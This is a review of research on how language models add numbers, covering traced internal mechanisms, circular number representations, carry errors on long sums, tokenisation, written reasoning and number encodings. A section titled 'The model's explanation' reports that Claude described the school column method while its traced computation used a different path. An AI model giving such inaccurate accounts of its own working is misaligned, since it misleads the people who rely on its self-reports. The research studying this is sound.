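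The model needs such a table because an ordinary unit can't detect a particular sum directly. Suppose a unit adds one contribution from each operand and switches on when the total passes a threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both use the same four contributions. If the unit switches on for both of the first two, it must therefore also switch on for at least one of the others, where the sum is 4 or 6. A network of such units can't detect a sum of 5 in one step, but it can first detect particular pairs of operands and then combine the results.

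### Finding and testing the two paths

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers (the layers between the attention steps). The replacement has 30 million units, called features. Few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. To interpret the arithmetic features, they recorded how active each one was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features influenced which others when the model calculated 36 + 59.

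The replacement only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested the traced paths by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for an operand ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for an operand ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two paths therefore respond partly separately, but the intervention doesn't simply swap one digit for another.

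Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

### Other places where 6 and 9 make 5

The feature for 6 and 9 also fires in text without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it fired where an observation started at minute 6 and the model had to predict the end, minute 45. It also fired in a table of costs that rose by about $9,000 per row.

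The most thoroughly tested example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses its table of last digits, since a stored answer to 36 + 59 would not help with the observation times.

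The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step without writing it out. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make 9 a more likely answer, but other features detect the multiplication that follows and help to turn the 9 into 27.

### The model's explanation

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before.

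The researchers attribute the mismatch between a model's explanation of how it adds and its actual method to the way it learns. Training on text teaches the model to reproduce the explanations people give, but it adds using whatever weights happen to produce correct answers, and nothing in training makes the explanation match the method.

Claude's explanation was partly right, because the model did look up 6 + 9. The tracing is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carry in the untraced part. Still, the example is a good reason not to treat a model's description of its method as evidence of how it calculates, at least when the description comes after the answer. If a model writes the column steps first, it can use them to produce the answer.

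### Neurons that fire on simple patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mixture of rules in the neurons of four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For Llama 3 8B, their main example, all operands and answers lay between 0 and 1,000, so each was one token.

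In a large language model, one neuron fires on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond to an even operand, or to an operand in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern or passes information to later layers, and together they usually give the correct answer the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

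The researchers first identified the attention heads and feed-forward layers that matter for arithmetic. With everything else set to its average activation, these parts kept 96% of the correct answer's score, on a scale where 0 means every part is set to its average. This is not 96% accuracy, and the test used only problems the full model got right. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one pattern from a list the researchers had drawn up.

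Accuracy on problems that matched a given pattern was 95%, and switching off all the neurons for that pattern lowered it by 29 points on average. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy remained fairly high because each problem also matches other patterns. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, brought accuracy close to zero. This was already true early in training, so the patterns don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

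There are 501,501 additions with answers up to 1,000 and only about 3,200 important neurons for addition, so the neurons can't be storing one sum each. But the account explains correct answers better than mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected problems with wrong answers to match fewer neurons, but found that they matched more, although those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

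### Numbers on several circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how models represent the numbers they add. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. The activations for each number fitted a combination of its positions on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and its position on a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix.

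| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | its last two digits are 95 |

The networks trained only on modular addition also turned numbers into angles, but the frequencies varied from one training run to the next. The periods in language models match decimal notation.

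The circle with period 100 could in principle determine the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. If each circle scores answers by a cosine, as in the modular-addition networks, this circle gives 94 and 96 a score of 0.998, almost as high as 95's score of 1. If all four circles count equally, 95 scores 4 and its neighbours only 1.1. However, 85 and 105 still score 3.8, because they differ from 95 only on the largest circle. This scoring therefore makes the last digit more reliable than the answer's overall size.

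To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with a different first operand and inserted activations for the original operand. In GPT-J, they measured how much this raised the score of the original answer.

| What they inserted for the operand a | Effect on a + b | Effect on a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its full activations | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Its position on the circles and the line | 7.21 | 5.16 |
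| The main directions in which activations vary | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| A smooth curve with no repeating part | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the circles and the line recovered 86% of the full effect with only nine numbers. For multiplication by 1.5, they recovered 66%, less than a general summary of the activations did. The models therefore probably represent numbers in other ways too.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring both operands' positions to the equals sign. Layers 14 to 18 then build the position of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. With all but 1% of its neurons fixed at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the circles and the line kept about 75% of that performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, but they suspect the model uses the same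 trigonometric identities as the modular-addition networks. They found weaker evidence for the method in Llama than in the other two models.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses one addition mechanism for several tasks. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then turns 14 into February. It does the same with weekdays and hours. Although the model represents the months on a circle of twelve, it does not add by moving round that circle, which is missing at the point where the model combines the two inputs.

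The addition happens mainly in layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the opposite direction, copying activations from the August question into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14.

For questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transferred activations still produced the right sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

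Addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, 0.2% of that layer's total. These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. Most of the errors in the second test came from sums with two large operands, so the researchers may have missed some neurons that represent size.

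Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by moving the sum to a new position on the circles, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of this research, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

Transfers that should have produced 14 also made 114 more likely. The two numbers have the same position on every circle listed above, because they differ by 100, which is a multiple of each period. Only a larger circle, the straight line or some other signal can separate them.

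### Shapes that belong to another quantity

A circle in the activations doesn't prove that a model calculates with it. The last digit of a sum, for example, depends on the last digits of the operands, so a pattern that seems to represent the answer may instead represent the operands. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues tested for this in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, using two-digit addition and multiplication (*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, 2026).

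Kumar and colleagues looked for the shape of each quantity, such as an operand, a carry or an answer digit, at five layers. The best fits were a helix whose width changes with the number and a torus, which combines two circles. When they removed related quantities from the activations, the shape stood out less clearly in 81% of 1,330 cases, and they call those shapes "inherited". Removing all the directions that carried a quantity lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average, and removing only the directions of its shape lowered it by 7.7. The drops were smaller for addition in Llama, at 6.3 and 2.0 points.

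Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all the criteria: the quantity was readable, had a well-supported shape of its own, and affected the answer. This is weaker evidence against the circle account than it may seem, because inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as the others, and a case counted only if its result was clear at every stage.

After the operands' effects were removed, none of the shapes for carries or answer digits counted as representing those quantities themselves. This result fits a method with no separate carry, but it is weak evidence that the model uses such a method. The operands completely determine the carry, so removing their effects could also remove a carry that the model uses.

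### Rules, circles or an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models add without an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied two of the same models, conclude that they do use one. Most of this conflict comes from describing the same calculation at different levels. A neuron that fires for even operands could be responding to the circle with period 2. The exact path in Claude, which finds the last digit, corresponds to the circle with period 10, and the rough path to the largest circle and the line. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found match simple patterns and also sort neatly by period.

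Researchers still disagree about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as one part of a larger collection of rules, and the measurements support this view. In GPT-J, the circles and the line recover most of the effect on addition and subtraction, but less on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, and the evidence for them is weaker in Llama. None of the studies found a mechanism that works through the columns from right to left. Satariyan and colleagues, whose small multiplication network formed an explicit carry, suggest that ordinary training text never requires a large model to learn one.

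These experiments don't test generalisation to unseen numbers either, because every number up to 1,000 almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training text. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers they had left out when fitting the helix also lay on it, but the model had already learned those numbers.

All the models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, and the largest open model here has 70 billion parameters. Newer models may add differently, and they can often write out steps instead of answering at once.

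### Operands longer than one token

A table of last digits gives the last digit of any sum, however long the operands are. The rough path is harder to extend to long numbers because its error must stay below 5, which is about 5% of the sum for 36 + 59 but only one part in two billion for a sum near ten billion. A model that adds long numbers must therefore look up the other digits too, and work out the carries between them.

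Some models have separate parts for different digits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that respond to the ones, tens or hundreds digits in three-digit sums without carries. They then copied one group's activations from one sum into another. For example, copying the ones group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 changed the second answer to 573. The table shows how often such a swap changed only the intended digit.

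| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These three models read a three-digit number as one token, so the division into digits doesn't come from the input format. Gemma 2 9B, which reads one digit per token, gave similar results. But the groups of neurons were large, covering about 60% of each layer in the smaller Llama model, and many swaps failed. Sums without carries also leave out the part that makes long addition difficult.

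Carries cause trouble when a model writes one digit per token, because it must write the highest digit first. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that such models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column adds up to 9, so that column alone doesn't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. In tests on three-digit sums, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B made most of their first-digit errors when the tens added up to 9.

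Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common and occurs in one column in ten, so the rule should score about 95%. Mistral scored 94.6% without a worked example in the prompt and 97.5% with one, while Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0%. Gemma therefore seems to get some information from beyond the next column. The rule is still a good description of where these models fail.

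Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied much longer operands. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its activations at each digit it wrote. The activations seem to represent the incoming carry as a continuous quantity, which depends on all the columns to the right. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so this quantity is

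14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is the whole part, 1. Adding it to 1 + 3 + 1 gives 6, the first digit of 651.

Wrong digits were often off by one, and they were most common when the quantity was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues attribute this to noise that pushes the model's estimate to the other side of that whole number. Most of their evidence comes from reading the model's activations, but they could also detect and correct some errors by checking the estimated carry against the column sum.

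This continuous carry resembles Claude's rough path and shares its weakness on long numbers. The carry into the highest column is exactly 1 in 45454 + 54546 = 100000 and 0.9999 in 45454 + 54545 = 99999. Each additional column that adds up to 9 makes the difference between them ten times smaller.

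## Large language models on sums of up to 100 digits

A language model can add 36 and 59 in a single pass, but to add two 100-digit numbers it has to align a hundred columns and get every carry right. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested how well leading models of 2025 could do this.

### Ten thousand sums for each model

The researchers, all at Google, drew 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models were GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running code. Several other wordings of the question made no significant difference.

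The scoring required an exact match but was otherwise lenient, so strict marking can't explain the failures. A program deleted all commas from the reply and picked the run of digits closest to the correct sum. If the sum was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct, while 9991234000 did not.

Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and beyond 50 digits they were far less accurate than a simple calculator. Larger models generally did better. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

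Some of these may not have been direct answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they reply, and the prompt restricts only the reply. Bie and colleagues don't report how much reasoning the models did, though they call them reasoning models.

### Shifted operands and borderline carries

Most wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but with the first number one place too far to the left it becomes

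5555550 + 123456 = 5679006

so an answer beginning with 567900 counts as a misalignment error. Bie and colleagues tried shifts of up to ten places in both directions and required the first six digits to match. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

A close carry error occurs immediately to the left of a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. In 10 + 19 = 29, the ones add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 3 as the first digit. In 11 + 19 = 30, the ones add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 2. Bie and colleagues looked only at the leftmost wrong digit in each answer. A randomly chosen wrong digit would fit the definition about 2% of the time.

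| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | Usual shift in misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | no consistent direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place |

The percentages are shares of each model's errors, not of all its answers. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were in carrying, which usually left the answer almost right. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligning the operands, which could make the whole answer wrong. Some models also produced runaway answers, sometimes thousands of digits long.

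The close carry errors fit the continuous carry that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, since a column total of 9 or 10 puts that carry close to 1. They also trained a small network to read the sum of a column's digits from the model's activations. It usually succeeded, which suggests that most wrong digits came from the carry rather than from adding the column incorrectly.

### The chance of getting every close carry right

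Suppose a model gets all ordinary columns right but makes an error at each close carry with probability p, independently of the others. It gets one close carry right with probability 1 − p and two with probability (1 − p)². For a sum with n close carries, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)^n

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has about 20. If the model gets 2% of close carries wrong, it gets 0.98²⁰ = 67% of 100-digit sums right, compared with 96% of ten-digit sums, which have about two close carries. To get 99% of 100-digit sums right, it could get only about one in 2,000 close carries wrong.

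Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate on these sums, so they could test the theory only by where the first carry error occurred. If the errors are independent, the probability that exactly i correct close carries come before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. The results were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma, but several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, among the lowest digits.

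The theory may not hold for sums with an obvious pattern. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model got 96.8–100% right on sums in which a carry passed through every column, but only 65.6–73.8% when the digits suggested a long carry that didn't happen. If the carry in the first group passed through columns whose digits add up to 9, each of those columns was a close carry, and independent errors would have made that group especially hard. A model might instead recognise a sum like 999999 + 1 as a whole. However, these scores combine direct answers with written reasoning, and the sums were much shorter than 100 digits.

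### Three digits to a token

GPT-5 did better when the number of digits in the operands was a multiple of three, and this advantage was clearest for long numbers. Its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left and puts any remaining digits in a shorter token at the end. An eight-digit number such as 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78, while a nine-digit number splits evenly into three tokens.

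Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also varied with a period of three. GPT-4o uses three-digit tokens, and token counts from Anthropic's interface suggest that Claude Opus 4.1 does too. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to give each digit its own token, showed no such pattern. Except in GPT-5, misaligned answers are typically off by one token, which the table shows as a shift of three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for the Google models.

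Models with one digit per token misaligned operands more often overall, so short tokens aren't the only cause of misalignment. Longer tokens may help because they leave fewer items to line up. A 100-digit number takes 100 tokens when split into single digits, but only 34 when split into groups of three.

Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, gives every token a fixed place value. In 12,345,678 the 345 counts thousands, and it would still do so if more digits stood in front of it. With groups from the left, the value of 345 depends on how many digits follow. A carry out of the highest column also disrupts left grouping, even when the operands have a multiple of three digits:

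| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 612 345 | 612 345 |
| Second operand | 512 345 | 512 345 |
| Sum | 112 469 0 | 1 124 690 |

On the right, the last token of the sum depends only on the last tokens of the operands, while on the left, the middle token 469 combines digits from both groups. About 60% of random sums of two equally long numbers are one digit longer than the operands.

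In 2024, Singh and Strouse tested how grouping digits affects GPT-4's arithmetic. Bie and colleagues report that accuracy improved when separators forced the model to group digits from the right, and that errors depended more on a digit's position than on how hard the sum was. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* adds that splitting numbers into single digits also helped.

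### Written reasoning in late 2026

The best models of late 2026 can reliably add 100-digit numbers when they write out their reasoning. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 20 sums at each of five lengths on 31 October 2026. The table shows how many sums the larger models got exactly right with reasoning switched on.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
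|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Mohsenvand contrasts these results with tool use, so the models presumably worked without code. Twenty sums per length is a small sample, because a model that was right 90% of the time would get all 20 correct about one time in eight.

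Many failures at 1,000 digits occurred because the model ran out of tokens. The limit was 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined, or about 33 per column. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors were replies that reached this limit. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within it and still gave wrong sums, with between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Those replies looked no different in form from correct ones.

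Reasoning can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) compared Gemini 3 with minimal and with high reasoning on 44 kinds of number task, including arithmetic, comparison and conversion between formats. High reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on the longer inputs but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on the shorter ones, and it used 21 times as many tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model Mohsenvand tested, got none of the sums right with or without reasoning, and reasoning reduced its score on products from 23 out of 120 to 3 because it kept writing until it hit the length limit.

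Qwen3.5-0.8B was also the only model that Mohsenvand tested without reasoning, so it is still unknown how well GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would add 100-digit numbers if they had to answer directly. An informal website, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), doesn't separate results with and without reasoning either. In its June 2026 update, three models got every multiplication right, up to a product of two nine-digit numbers that no model had solved in May 2025. The earlier result is doubtful, though, because the site had calculated the expected answer in JavaScript, which rounded the 18-digit product and made it wrong.

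### Following a written rule

A correct sum doesn't show that a model followed the steps it wrote down. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave older open models the rule for column addition and asked them to write out the state after every column. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35 digits. Even at five digits, 66 of its 90 correct sums had a mistake in the written steps.

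Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, makes a small model follow the rule exactly by limiting what it can read. An ordinary program lays out the sum on a grid and shows the model one column at a time, as an image of three cells holding the carry and the two digits. The model returns the column total, and the program writes it down. Nothing else passes from one step to the next. Addition needs only 242 different images, 200 for the possible combinations of a carry and two digits and 42 with blank cells.

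Mohsenvand fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B on these and on the images for other operations, 2,446 in all, and then checked its output on every one. Before fine-tuning, the model got only 12 right. If it gets all of them right, it will be right on numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding program works correctly. Sketchpad solved all 220 sums and products in the comparison.

In ordinary written reasoning, each step can also depend on everything written before it. Mohsenvand proved that in that case no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length, by constructing models that pass every test up to a chosen length and fail on longer inputs. Sketchpad avoids this problem, but the program decides which digits belong together and when to move on, so the model only has to learn the column table.

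### Errors that remain with code

Running code removes nearly all the arithmetic from the model's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually added the numbers with a short Python script, and it was the only model in the study by Bie and colleagues whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers got longer. It still made some errors, sometimes because it didn't use the tool and sometimes because it copied the script's result incorrectly.

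With word problems, the model must also translate the question into a calculation. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained to write ordinary reasoning, Python programs or programs in Lean, a language for formal proofs. On 500 questions, both kinds of program did better than ordinary reasoning, with no significant difference between the two. All 500 Python programs ran, so any wrong answers came from programs that calculated the wrong thing.

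Mohsenvand found similar errors when a version of the small model had to decide when to use Sketchpad. The model called the tool in 98.9% of the cases that needed it, but wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems. Training it to use the tool also reduced its accuracy on new grade-school problems by 5.8 percentage points.

### Designed codes for numbers

Another approach is to give the model a vector calculated from the number instead of a sequence of digit tokens. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh, 2026) reviews several such encodings and proposes another.

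| Code | What the model receives for 372 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| xVal | one learned vector multiplied by the rescaled value | neighbouring large numbers look almost the same |
| FoNE (Fourier number embeddings) | positions on circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000 | needs two vector entries per digit |
| BitTokens | the binary digits of 1.453125 × 2⁸ | keeps about 16 decimal digits |
| Value-aware token | a token calculated from 372, followed by the usual digit tokens | tested only up to 7 digits |
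| Neural Isomorphic Fields | a separate slot for each decimal place | has a fixed number of slots |

xVal has the precision problems of any scalar encoding. According to Ni, it works well for scientific data but poorly for tasks that need exact digits.

FoNE encodes a number x as the sine and cosine of 2πx/10, 2πx/100 and so on, similar to the circular representations that language models learn on their own. It doesn't add the angles, so the language model still has to learn to do that.

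Longer numbers also land on parts of the largest circles that no training number reached. If training numbers have at most six digits, they cover only the first tenth of the circle with period ten million, while an eight-digit number can land anywhere on it. This is similar to the unused top digit in binary encoding, although here the network was trained on part of the circle.

BitTokens, from Kreitner and colleagues, store a number in 64-bit floating-point format, so a 100-digit number would lose more than 80 digits of precision before the model started to add.

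The value-aware token summarises a number's value and goes in front of its ordinary digits. When the model writes a number, it has to predict this token before the digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* tested the method on small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The better version of the token raised exact match across all tasks from 68.7% to 72.4%. Addition improved only slightly, from 66.0% to 68.2%, but multiplication rose from 24.5% to 36.7% and division with a fractional answer from 46.4% to 64.6%. Accuracy on remainders fell slightly. A competing method, which writes the number of digits first, was much better at multiplication (54.5%) but worse at addition (53.3%).

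Neural Isomorphic Fields go further by training the operations together with the code. One network turns the digits into a vector, and others add, multiply or compare such vectors. Training supervises each small step of a multiplication, similar to the extra training on running totals that helped the small multiplication network. With large enough vectors, Sadeghi and colleagues report over 99.7% exact match for both addition and multiplication on numbers of up to 200 digits. But the parts of those numbers stay within the lengths used in training, so this isn't evidence of length generalisation. Inside a language model, the trained operations raised accuracy on word problems with 14- to 20-digit numbers from 12.0% to 39.7%.

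### A few digits beyond training

In October 2026, Barman and colleagues tested whether designed codes help existing language models add numbers longer than those in training. They trained each model on 50,000 sums and then tested it on operands up to four digits longer.

They encoded numbers in two ways. For the smaller models, they replaced each number with a single vector and a list of its digits by column, starting with the ones. For 372 + 158, the lists were 2, 7, 3 and 8, 5, 1. They also added a separate output network that wrote the answer in the same order. For the larger models, they kept the ordinary tokens and added a vector containing FoNE-style waves and the number's approximate size. They also tried column positions similar to McLeish and colleagues' Abacus embeddings on Qwen3-0.6B.

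| Model | Longest operand in training | Added code | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | none | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | column lists | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | none | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | column lists | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
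| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | waves and size | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | waves and size | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | waves and size | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The codes helped every model at one or two extra digits, but most of the benefit disappeared at three or four. GPT-2 small and SmolLM-135M performed very differently without the column lists and almost identically with them. This suggests that most of the performance with the lists came from the added number network, which also limited how many extra digits the models could handle. Each column in the lists has its own position vector, and training on six-digit numbers never uses the vectors for higher columns.

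Column positions worked best, but they were far less effective here than in the small transformers of McLeish and colleagues, which also trained on up to 20 digits and averaged 92.9% on sums of up to 100 digits. Ni argues more generally that changes to tokens and positions work best when a model is trained with them from the start, and often do little for one that has already learned to process numbers another way. The amount of training may also have contributed to the gap.

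Barman and colleagues also checked whether Llama-3.2-1B had the information it needed. Without the added code, a linear read-out of the model's activations found the last digit of the sum 12.7% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With the code, it succeeded 84.8% of the time, yet the model still failed on longer sums. They conclude that a model can have useful information about a sum without having a rule for adding. However, the read-out used only numbers below 1,000, so the model may have lacked that information for the 18- and 19-digit numbers on which it failed.
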